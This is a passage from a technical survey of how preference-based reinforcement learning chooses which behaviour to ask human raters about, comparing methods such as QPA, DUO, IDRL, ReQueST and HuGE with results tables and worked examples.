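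But the bound only covers the evaluation of the agent's current behaviour. In the corridor example, suppose the reward model is correct for the left corridor but predicts a reward of 0 for the right corridor, where the true reward is 3. The agent goes right in 1% of runs, so the average reward error is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. The error can't build up over later steps because there are none, so the bound guarantees a nearly perfect evaluation, even though the agent is missing a reward three times as large as the one it usually collects. Low error on current behaviour makes it safe to refine that behaviour, but it doesn't rule out better behaviour elsewhere.

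### Results on simulated robots

The main tests used six locomotion tasks from DMControl, a set of simulated bodies that learn to stand, walk or run, and three tasks from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm handles everyday objects. A program answered the queries according to the true reward. All methods learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for varied actions. SURF, the other baseline, adds labels that the reward model predicts with high confidence. In the table, DMControl scores are returns and MetaWorld scores are success rates, both averaged over five runs.

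| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlock door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
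| Open drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Open door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods on every task. On Walker walk, it scored 672 with only 60 labels, while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150 labels. The robot-arm results are much less certain because QPA led PEBBLE by 4 to 7 percentage points, and the standard deviations were mostly around 40 points. Even on Quadruped walk, where QPA was ahead by 179, both methods had standard deviations of about 300.

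The table also compares complete methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of query choice. When Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time, recent queries helped on their own, but the method also needed the extra training on recent experience. The snippets helped in most tasks.

Two people then gave 100 labels for the Cheetah task, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. Their labels also exposed a flaw in the simulated rater, which scores this task only by forward speed and so ranked a robot sliding on its back above one standing still. People would normally prefer the standing robot, and the agent trained on the two people's labels ran more naturally.

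### Whether exploring through queries wastes feedback

In another ablation on locomotion tasks, Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from the newest trajectories. Performance fell in both cases. They conclude that using queries to search for high-reward regions can waste feedback, because a random draw from old experience finds such a region only by chance. They argue that when labels are few, it is better to give the current policy local guidance.

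The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The replay buffer contains only what the agent has already done, so sampling it at random doesn't explore anything new. The ablation therefore compares random old behaviour with random recent behaviour.

The tasks also favour local guidance. In most of them, the true reward rises with forward speed and an upright body, so small improvements to the agent's current gait slightly increase the reward, and the rater can recognise them. If a task gave no reward until the agent completed a long sequence of actions, the rater would have no such small improvements to reward.

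Finally, QPA's agents began with 9,000 steps of exploration without any reward, and SAC's bonus then kept their actions varied. Performance fell when Hu and colleagues removed the bonus. They recommend against exploring with the queries, but not against exploring with the agent. The ablation therefore doesn't show what happens when the agent itself explores too little, as agents trained with on-policy methods are prone to do.

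Later experiments found cases where QPA does badly. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, trained three agents together on one reward model. The first agent only maximizes the predicted reward. The other two also get a bonus for visiting states that distinguish them from the rest of the group, as long as their predicted return is at least 90% of the first agent's. The rater compares segments across the group. In a 2D navigation task much like the one that motivated QPA, the average returns over five runs were as follows, with scores nearer zero being better:

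| Queries | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 |
| 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 |
| 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 |
| 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 |

With eight or fewer queries, QPA scored below even PEBBLE, although its results varied widely from run to run. With ten, it scored above both PEBBLE and PB². In one illustrated case, QPA and PB² learned similar reward models from the same four answers, and both models gave higher reward to the wrong part of the map. After sixteen more answers, one of the PB² agents had found the way to the high-reward region, but QPA's agent was still in the wrong part, which is the failure that the error bound does not rule out.

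Driss and colleagues also found that recent runs of one agent can be hard to tell apart. QPA and PB² did about equally well on DMControl tasks when the simulated rater answered perfectly. When the rater answered at random for pairs of segments whose returns were within 10% of each other, PB² reached a return of about 750 on Walker walk, compared with roughly 400 for QPA. Hu and colleagues had noticed a milder form of the same problem. Shrinking the query buffer below ten trajectories didn't always help, possibly because the segments became too similar to be informative.

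In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested QPA on six MetaWorld tasks. QPA averaged 53% success, the same as PEBBLE, with 90% on locking a door but only 26% on closing a window. The version of SENIOR built on PEBBLE averaged 86%. Unlike QPA, it draws queries from the whole replay buffer, and it picks pairs in which the robot arm moves a lot and in different directions. It also gives the agent a bonus for visiting rarely visited states that resemble ones people have preferred. The 86% reflects both the query rule and the bonus, but in an ablation on a related base method, each helped on its own. These results suggest that old experience can be worth asking about if the rule picks pairs that are meaningful and easy to judge.

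A compromise is to ask about behaviour close to the current policy as well as the behaviour it produces now. Zhu et al., in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the most damaging reward-model errors lie just outside the labelled behaviour, because the next policy update moves the agent there. Their method has the agent explore thinly sampled regions near the current policy and queries a mix of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories. They report that it uses feedback more efficiently than the methods they compared it with.

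### Choosing among recent segments

QPA asks about recent behaviour but pairs the recent segments at random, which can be wasteful in a task with several stages. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to walk to an object, grasp it and carry it back. If one segment shows walking and the other grasping, the rater has to compare two different skills. In a task with ten stages and five possible actions in each, only about 8% of random pairs of stage-action combinations fall within one stage.

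People who compared segments from expert runs on a window-opening task tended to prefer the later segment. Such preferences show which stage is closer to completion but give little information about what to do within a stage. Luan and colleagues prove that if preferences between stages completely override differences within them, the number of extra queries random pairing needs can grow with the square of the number of stages. Their method estimates how easily the current policy gets from one state to another, groups nearby states into stages by this measure, and favours comparisons within a stage. Because the estimate depends on the current policy, the stages shift as the agent improves.

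*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) favours queries about the agent's current behaviour and combines this with the uncertainty rules from the previous section. It selects queries in three steps.

The first step scores every stored trajectory by how well it matches the current policy:

O(trajectory) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

DUO scores each trajectory by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the current policy would give to its actions. It subtracts the average score, divides by the standard deviation and sets negative results to zero, then samples trajectories in proportion to the resulting values. If four trajectories score −100, −120, −180 and −200, the average is −150, so DUO draws the first with probability 62.5%, the second with probability 37.5%, and never the other two. DUO can still draw an old trajectory if the current policy would probably repeat its actions, whereas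 QPA discards it because of its age.

However, the score measures the probability of one exact sequence of actions, which can differ greatly from how often the policy visits a region. Suppose the agent turns right 1% of the time and then follows a single fixed path. That run has a probability of 1% and a score of log 0.01 = −4.6. If the agent turns left 99% of the time and then picks one of four actions at random five times, each particular run has a probability of about 0.1% and a score of −6.9. The run on the right scores higher, even though the agent rarely goes right. DUO therefore favours runs in which the policy's actions are mostly predictable, and these aren't always in the regions the policy visits most often.

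The second step cuts the sampled trajectories into random pairs of segments and looks for pairs with an uncertain winner. Three reward models each predict the chance that the rater will prefer the first segment. DUO discards every pair for which all three predict the same winner, then ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction. Predictions of 20%, 55% and 90% give a gap of 70 percentage points, while 45%, 50% and 55% give a gap of only 10. Like disagreement, this measure gives a low rank to pairs for which every model predicts close to 50%. However, the filter would keep pair C from the earlier table (30% and 70%) but discard pair D (70% and 99%), which has the higher information gain.

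The third step removes near-duplicates. DUO represents each query by the difference in predicted reward between its two segments at each time step. It groups similar queries with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and sends the rater the query nearest the centre of each group. A heuristic sets the number of groups, so the number of queries sent varies from session to session.

### How well DUO works

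Feng and colleagues compared DUO with QPA, PEBBLE, SURF and two other methods on three locomotion and four robot-arm tasks, with five runs per method and between 200 and 10,000 queries per task. DUO had the best final performance on most tasks. On Quadruped walk, it came close to SAC trained on the true reward. QPA was slightly better on Cheetah run. All the methods reached similar final performance on the door-opening task, but DUO learned faster and used only about 2,760 queries, while the others used almost their whole query budgets.

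Part of DUO's improvement comes from timing. Because DUO drops redundant questions, its budget lasts longer, and more of its queries are about the later, better policy. When Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' queries over a similar period on Quadruped walk, all of them improved, but DUO stayed ahead. Timing mattered little in most of the B-Pref tasks, so the benefit probably depends on the task and on how early the budget would otherwise run out. In separate ablations, removing any one of DUO's three steps worsened its results.

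The team also tested DUO with five kinds of irrational simulated teacher from B-Pref. On Quadruped walk, DUO did better than almost all the other methods with each teacher, but QPA did slightly better with the one that gives wrong answers at a certain rate. The pattern on Walker walk was similar. DUO's diversity filter may partly explain its weaker result with the mistaken teacher, because the answers to several similar queries can outweigh one wrong answer, and the filter removes most similar queries.

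There was also a small test in which a single user, who already knew the task, tried to teach the four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. After 150 answers, the agent trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand.

### What carries over to on-policy learning

QPA and DUO train their agents with SAC, which is off-policy. Their results are evidence for on-policy queries, but they don't solve the selection problem for an on-policy learner. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that on-policy methods don't have query-policy misalignment, because their only candidates are segments from the current policy. They still prefer off-policy learning for its efficiency, and their results table doesn't include an on-policy learner.

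In PPO, QPA's selection rule would amount to picking random segments from the latest batch. That is passive exploration, which on-policy learners already do by default and which provably fails on some tasks. PPO has no counterpart to QPA's extra training on recent experience, because it doesn't store old runs. PPO could still use DUO's second and third steps, or STAIR's preference for comparisons within a stage, to choose among the segments in a new batch. Whether these would help is an open question, because a single batch from one policy is a much narrower pool than a replay buffer, and its segments are more likely to resemble one another.

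### When the judgment depends on the policy

If people judge an action by comparing it with what the agent usually does, their label can become wrong as the agent improves. So far we have assumed that labels stay correct, and considered only the risk that they describe behaviour the agent no longer shows.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds, some workers saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, others saw an "alright" dog that took a detour around them, and the rest saw a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the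 detour. The table gives the ratings for the dog's first step in that round.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a dog perform badly tended to praise the same step that everyone else tended to criticize. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. Suppose the fork in the corridor example also has a dead end with a reward of 0. If the agent always walks into the dead end, going left has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and a trainer would praise it. If the agent always goes left, the advantage is 0, and the trainer has no reason to comment. Once the agent goes right almost every time, going left has an advantage of 1 − 3 = −2, and the trainer would criticize it.

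This explains why the sign changes, but it doesn't fit all the ratings. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of about zero, yet it got the lowest average rating. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant. Still, people were clearly comparing the dog with something besides its own average performance, perhaps the best route they knew.

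MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). It has no reward model. The trainer's score f goes directly into the policy-gradient update:

change in weights = learning rate × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

If f equals the advantage, this update converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. COACH learns from each action as the current policy takes it, so both the learning and the feedback are on-policy. The trainer selects states by watching the agent and deciding when to react.

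In a demonstration, one of the researchers taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, each in under two minutes. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The researcher stopped praising what the robot already did well and concentrated on what still needed work. This is a way of choosing high-impact states by eye, and it only works if someone can watch the whole run.

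TAMER, the comparison method, can learn the wrong behavior from praise because it does not account for this way of giving feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) classes TAMER's model of feedback as policy-independent, because it treats each score as a lasting measure of how good an action is. MacGlashan and colleagues gave a TAMER robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward for doing so, and it drove forward. That reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER had lowered its estimate for staying still. In COACH, any praise for an action makes that action more likely.

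COACH normally uses each piece of feedback once, which is inefficient for a neural network that needs many updates. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) therefore introduced Deep COACH, which adds a replay buffer. The buffer stores windows of up to ten steps, each ending in a positive or negative signal from the trainer, and reuses them for later updates. Deep COACH weights stored actions by the same kind of probability ratio that Ackermann and colleagues use for old comparisons. Two of the researchers used it to teach agents in the video game Minecraft to reach a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes of training and fewer than 100 signals. The trainers gave less feedback as the agents improved, as the policy-dependent account predicts.

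The weights correct for changes in how often the agent takes an action, but they don't update the trainer's old feedback. Suppose the agent at the fork goes left half the time and into the dead end the other half. Its average reward is 0.5, so going left has an advantage of 0.5 and earns praise. Later, the agent goes left 90% of the time and right 10%. Its average reward is now 1.2, and the advantage of going left has fallen to −0.2. The stored praise should now be mild criticism, but its weight rises to 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each replay pushes the agent further towards the mediocre left corridor.

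Late in the patrol task, the Deep COACH agent sometimes cut through the middle of the room after a few replayed updates, but usually corrected itself soon after. Arumugam and colleagues attribute these lapses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new updates to a neural network overwrite what it had learned. Outdated labels could also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

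Comparisons avoid part of this problem. If a rater judges two actions in the same state against the agent's usual standard, that standard cancels out. But most methods compare segments that start in different states, where the agent's usual standard may differ. A rater who values improvement might prefer an unusually good move from a bad position to an ordinary move from a good one, then reverse that preference once the agent makes the good move routinely. The dog experiment used ratings of single steps, so it doesn't show how often comparisons become outdated this way.

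## Asking about behaviour the agent does not yet show

Asking only about recent behaviour works well if small changes to that behaviour lead to the goal. If the goal requires very different behaviour, the rater has to see examples that the current policy rarely or never produces. Researchers have produced such examples by training extra policies that visit other states, and by generating imagined runs from a model of the environment. A third method uses people's answers to decide where the agent explores next. Hu and colleagues argued against exploratory queries, but they had drawn old experience at random, while these methods look for particular behaviour.

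### Telling plausible policies apart

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The foods are a cherry, a pear, an apple and corn. The robot can take only four steps, and only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot needs ratings for only the apple and the corn to choose between them. A rule that tries to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four foods.

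Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) applies this reasoning to any task. It maintains a probability distribution over the reward functions that fit the answers so far, and works as follows:

1. It draws several reward functions from the distribution and trains a policy for each. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, produces a set of candidates that could each still be optimal.
2. It finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
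3. It picks the query whose answer would reveal most about that difference.
4. It updates the distribution with the answer and repeats.

Steps 2 and 3 can be written as two formulas:

(π₁, π₂) = the pair of candidates with the largest H(G(π) − G(π′))

next query = the query q with the largest I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q)

G(π) is the still uncertain return of policy π, H is entropy, and I is information gain. Here, information gain measures what an answer reveals about which of two policies is better and by how much, rather than what it reveals about the reward model, as is usual.

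The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards of all states, each weighted by how often the policy visits that state. The difference between two returns is therefore

G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σₛ [f₁(s) − f₂(s)] r(s)

where f₁(s) and f₂(s) are the two policies' visits to state s. If both policies visit a state equally often, its reward drops out. Suppose the robot's uncertainty about the cherry and the pear has a variance of 9 each, and its uncertainty about the apple and the corn has a variance of 1 each. The difference between the routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's, which has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 if the two are independent. An exact rating of the apple halves this to 1. Rating the cherry leaves it at 2, even though the cherry's reward is far more uncertain.

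IDRL also avoids the far room in the corridor example. The right corridor is best in 20% of the reward functions IDRL might draw, and the left corridor is best in the other 80%. The far room is never best, so no candidate goes there and nobody has to judge it. Lindner and colleagues normally used five draws, which here gives a 67% chance that at least one candidate goes right. That candidate goes right every time, so comparing one of its runs with one of the current policy's gives an informative left-right comparison 99% of the time, against 2% for two runs of the current policy.

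IDRL's rule is closer to the value of information than most, but the two can still differ because the entropy of a difference depends on its spread, not its average. Suppose the uncertainty is normally distributed, and one candidate policy is ahead of another by an estimated 10, with a standard deviation of 4, while two others are estimated to be level, with a standard deviation of 3. IDRL would query the first pair, although there is only a 0.6% chance that its order is wrong. Learning the first difference exactly would add about 0.01 to expected return, compared with about 1.2 for the second. Thompson sampling makes such lopsided pairs rare because it seldom draws a policy that is almost certainly worse, but this protection weakens if the candidates are out of date.

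### Results and computing cost of IDRL

All the feedback in the experiments came from programs. In small grids with random walls and 20 objects, IDRL found better policies than the other rules with few queries. One of those rules, expected policy divergence, picks the query that would change the current policy most. A large change is not necessarily an improvement, and predicting the change requires training a new policy for every possible query. In a driving simulator, IDRL was only slightly better than ordinary information gain.

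In a harder test, two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", had to move along a 13-cell passage and stop at a goal. The simulated expert rated short clips. The table gives the regret after 20 queries, which is the return of a policy trained on the true reward minus the return of the learned policy.

| Selection rule | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
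| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, updated twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

With an update for every query, IDRL's regret was about 80% lower than that of choosing queries at random for the swimmer, and 85% lower for the ant. Its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall, which is good evidence that a better policy doesn't require a reward model that is better everywhere.

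IDRL needed about 40 hours per run to achieve this gain, compared with two to three hours for the simpler rules. Updating the candidates only once cut IDRL's time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but lost much of the gain.

The set-up also made selection easier than it would be for an on-policy learner. The clips came from a fixed exploration policy that travelled the whole passage, so IDRL could request feedback about the goal before its own policy could reach it. IDRL first selected clips from near the starting position, then from other parts of the passage as the learned policy began to move.

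Lindner and colleagues built a second version for neural networks, with three candidate policies that keep training instead of restarting. It takes clips from runs of both the current policy and the candidates. Over eight standard control tasks with 1,400 synthetic comparisons each, it learned faster on average than random choice or ordinary information gain. It was clearly ahead on Hopper, but about level on Walker2d and worse than random choice on HalfCheetah. Taking clips from the candidates' runs usually helped, but was harmful on Swimmer. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation comes from which queries are available. A run took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the other rules.

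IDRL removes one difficulty of on-policy learning, because the behaviour the rater judges no longer has to come from the current policy. But it assumes that acting in the environment taklittle effort and that the distribution over rewards is trustworthy. The candidate policies must also be able to learn their tasks. On a long chain of states, for example, a candidate whose sampled reward lies at the far end still has to find it. PB² later used several agents for a similar purpose.

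The neural-network tests also trained every policy with SAC, which is off-policy. IDRL can in principle work with any RL algorithm, but PPO would need new runs for each candidate policy, whereas an off-policy learner could reuse experience across them.

### Judging imagined runs

Even with extra candidates, some policy has to visit a state before a person can judge it, which is a serious problem if the state is dangerous. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed showing people imagined runs instead. Its method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then constructs runs with this model, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

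To construct a run τ, ReQueST searches for the sequence of states and actions that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) scores how useful it would be to have the run τ judged, and p(τ) is the run's probability under the model. A high λ keeps the run realistic. With λ = 0, the search can produce runs that could never happen.

Reddy and colleagues regarded the value of information as the ideal J but too hard to compute, so they used four substitutes and generated one run for each in every round:

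- Maximum disagreement among four reward models finds behaviour whose label is likely to change their predictions.
- Maximum predicted reward finds behaviour that the reward model may overrate.
- Minimum predicted reward adds examples of danger, which are otherwise rare in the data.
- Maximum novelty finds runs unlike those already labelled.

Asking about behaviour with the lowest predicted reward also lets the rater correct some of the underestimates that on-policy learning tends to preserve, although Reddy and colleagues included these queries mainly to find unsafe states.

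The clearest demonstration of ReQueST used a map with a goal in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. The agent started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right, next to the trap, during the test. The first labels came from demonstrations that ended at the goal, so the reward model wrongly predicted that going further up and to the right would be even better. The maximum-reward queries therefore showed states in that corner, which the simulated user labelled neutral. ReQueST's reward model eventually recognized every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that used only labels on real runs from the training environment never learned about the trap, and 75% of their test runs ended in it.

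This test was very favourable to ReQueST. It used a hand-written model of the environment, and each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, which the real agent could not make. The experiment therefore shows how useful it is to ask about any place when a model of the environment already exists. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than asking about real runs, and sometimes did worse. Most RL is like this, at least until someone deploys the agent elsewhere.

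A car-racing game gave stronger evidence, because the starting conditions were the same and ReQueST had to learn its model from images. It still beat the methods that used real runs, which rarely showed the car leaving the road. It also beat random samples from the same model, so the choice of imagined runs mattered. Removing the minimum-reward queries hurt performance most, whereas on the map only removing the disagreement queries hurt it. Realism mattered in the game too, where the best results came from runs that were possible under the learned model.

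ReQueST also changes how the agent uses a label. Its agent plans by simulating different actions and choosing those with the highest predicted reward. If a label shows that the right corridor is worth 3, a planner can go right on the next run, whereas a policy-gradient method would shift toward it only gradually.

### Testing imagined runs with people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a later test in which human contractors gave all the feedback. The agent saw a 3D arena in first person. It had to eat two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

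Twenty contractors first spent eight hours each exploring the arenas, with instructions to go everywhere but stay safe. The team used their 15,000 runs to train a video model to predict what the agent would see next. It took another eight hours to draw reward sketches for 500 imagined clips of random behaviour. These sketches are curves drawn under the video to show how well the agent is doing at each moment. The team then generated 100 clips with the highest predicted reward and 100 with the lowest, without using disagreement or novelty as criteria. Sketching these clips took two more hours.

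Of the 170 hours of human work in ReQueST, 10 went into judging behaviour and 160 into the model that made the imagined clips possible. The model can serve many tasks in the same environment, which would spread that work across them, but for a single task ReQueST saves labels by using much more human time on the model.

The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved randomly ate one and fell off in about half its runs. A standard RL agent trained on the true reward learned to eat all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before learning not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and contractors caused all of them while exploring. When the team removed the unsafe human runs and repeated the whole procedure, the agent was about as safe as before, because the contractors had also given low scores to clips where the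 agent only came close to the edge.

In another version, a pair of red blocks transmitted the agent's reward, which increased with the distance between them. The standard RL agent pushed the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because it learned from the sketches and received low scores near the blocks.

None of the comparisons left out the 200 chosen clips, so the study doesn't show how much selection contributed. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and only about 10 of them showed the agent eating an apple. Random actions inside a model, like passive exploration outside it, rarely produce examples of success. When contractors gave simple labels (good, unsafe or neutral) instead of sketches, the reward model had only those 10 successes to learn from, and the agent barely managed one apple. Sketches helped because they also rewarded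 the agent for approaching an apple.

The quality of the video model limited both the agent and the feedback. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. Contractors were instructed to draw a score of 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening. More data helped up to a point, but even a model trained on 100,000 runs had these faults. Video models have improved greatly since 2022, so this limit is probably less severe today.

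Part of the reward was also automatic, rather than coming from people. The sketches rewarded being near an apple, so the best strategy would have been to stand next to one forever. The team therefore added a bonus for moments when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes collected this bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away, which it could do repeatedly.

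ReQueST lets people judge states that no policy has visited, but someone must first gather the experience needed to build a model of the environment. Random exploration will not reach the far end of a long chain of states, so a person who already knows the way may have to gather that experience. The method also needs warning signs that people can recognize before an accident. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there is almost no warning between a safe state and a broken cup.

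### Using comparisons only to direct exploration

In the methods so far, human judgments determine the reward, so a systematic mistake by the raters can become part of the agent's aim. In Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), presented in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023), the judgments affect only where the agent explores. The method assumes that the goal is already known, such as a picture of three blocks stacked in the right order. People say which of two states the agent has reached is closer to that goal.

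HuGE repeats the following steps:

1. A network called the goal selector learns from the comparisons to estimate the distance d(s) from each visited state s to the goal.
2. HuGE picks a visited state, with a preference for states that seem close to the goal.
3. The agent tries to return to the chosen state, then takes random actions from there.
4. The policy learns from the resulting runs without using any human labels.

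In step 2, HuGE picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−α d(s)), where α sets how strongly the choice depends on the goal selector. If α = 1 and the agent has reached three states with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3, HuGE picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

Step 4 uses hindsight relabelling. If the agent tried to reach state A but ended up in state B, the run still shows how to reach B. HuGE therefore relabels each run with the states it actually reached and trains the policy to imitate the actions that led there. The agent gradually learns to reach every state it has visited, so once exploration reaches the real goal, the agent can learn to go there too.

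Wrong feedback therefore slows learning without changing its objective. Suppose the raters get the three states in the example backwards, so that the estimated distances are 3, 2 and 1. The agent now explores from the truly closest state 9% of the time instead of 67%, about seven times less often. But it still goes there, and whatever it finds is still a valid demonstration. An agent that used the same estimate as its reward would learn to stay in the furthest state. HuGE's protection depends on not favouring the state with the lowest estimated distance too strongly, though. With α = 3, the same mistake reduces visits to the closest state from 95% to 0.2%, a factor of about 400.

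Returning to promising states also helps with long tasks. Random actions complete the earlier chain of 20 two-way choices about once in a million runs. If the agent could reliably return to the furthest point it had reached and try one new action per run, each further step would take two runs on average, and the whole chain about 40. Comparisons help by identifying which visited state is furthest along.

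Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks with synthetic comparisons. They also trained PPO on a reward model learned from comparisons, which makes this a rare test against standard on-policy RLHF. They trained a third agent using PPO, with the exact scoring rule that produced the synthetic labels as its reward. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over four runs, where lower is better. Units differ between tasks.

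| Task | HuGE | PPO, learned reward | PPO, exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Opening three kitchen doors | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building with four blocks | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

In the two block tasks, PPO failed even with the exact rule because of poor exploration, so more or better-chosen comparisons could hardly have helped the version with a learned reward. In the maze, PPO succeeded with the exact rule but not with the learned reward, which suggests that the reward model was the problem. Torne and colleagues did not tune the scoring rules for PPO, so a more carefully designed reward might have narrowed the gap.

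They also added noise to the simulated rater's distances in the four-rooms task. With large errors, the goal selector's estimate had three peaks, only one of which was at the goal. The agent learned to reach the goal as well as the two false peaks, but took longer. It succeeded even when they stopped updating the goal selector before the agent had reached the final room. In another test, when they asked for comparisons more often, the agent needed less practice but more labels in total. Five comparisons at a time worked about as well as 20 or 100.

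In a test with people, 109 acquaintances of the team in 13 countries gave 2,678 comparisons for the kitchen task. The recommended 30 comparisons took less than two minutes per person on average, and the agent trained on their answers did better than one trained on synthetic labels. HuGE also trained a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations per task. The arm learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 labels over 20 to 30 hours, and to draw the letter U with 150 labels over six hours.

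HuGE is robust because it needs less from human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term RLHF for learning from feedback that defines an agent's objective, and distinguish this from using feedback to drive exploration or speed up learning, as HuGE does. HuGE needs a goal that someone can specify as a state, and it counts any run that ends there as a success, so a rater can't use it to teach the robot to avoid knocking over a glass on the way. There is also no goal state to give the agent for a task such as writing a helpful answer, where the difficulty is saying what counts as helpful.

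HuGE is not an on-policy method either, because its policy learns from a growing store of old runs and random exploration. An on-policy learner could still use HuGE's second and third steps by starting some episodes from states people consider promising. The policy would then spend a larger share of its time near those states, which would increase their weight in the policy gradient. But the learner would still need a reward, and if that reward came from the same comparisons, the raters' mistakes could again affect the agent's objective.

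## Choosing single states to label when each reward has a price

Most of the work so far fixes a label budget in advance and uses a rule to allocate it. In another line of research, every label has a price and the agent decides whether to pay it. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, defines this problem formally. At each step, the agent picks an action and decides whether to pay a fixed cost c to see the reward for it. The agent's goal is to maximize total reward, including the rewards it doesn't see, minus total query cost.

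Each label here is the reward for a single state and action, so it is informative without comparison with a second segment. The agent can query only the reward for its current state and action, so every query is on-policy.

### Weighing a label against its later use

In the corridor example, a perfect answer about the right corridor is worth 0.4 per run. To get it, the agent must pay c and go right once, giving up a certain reward of 1 for an expected 0.6. If c = 10, the total cost is 10.4, which the agent recovers after 26 later runs. It should never ask if only 20 runs are left, but if 1,000 are left it should ask immediately, because each run without the answer loses 0.4 on average.

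Krueger and colleagues first study bandits, which are tasks with one state and several actions, or arms, that each give a random reward with a fixed average. The best strategy is to query rewards for a while and then stop for good. If a query isn't worth its price now, it won't be worth it at the next step either, because the agent will have no new information and less time to use the answer.

Putting a price on observations makes the problem fundamentally harder. Suppose the averages of two arms differ by Δ. It takes about 1/Δ² observations to tell them apart. In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse arm loses only Δ, so the learning costs about 1/Δ in total. If every observation also costs c, learning costs about c/Δ², even when little is at stake. An agent that never learns the difference may lose nΔ over n steps. The worst gap is the one at which learning and not learning cost the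 same:

ordinary bandit: 1/Δ = nΔ, so the loss grows as n^(1/2)

paid observations: c/Δ² = nΔ, so the loss grows as n^(2/3)

Over a million steps, that is a loss on the order of 1,000 against 10,000, ignoring constants and the size of c.

The usual ways of balancing exploration against reward don't determine when the agent should ask for a reward label. Optimistic methods assume the best plausible reward for each action, and Thompson sampling draws one plausible reward function and acts on it. Both then treat the reward function as known, so the agent has no reason to pay to see the reward.

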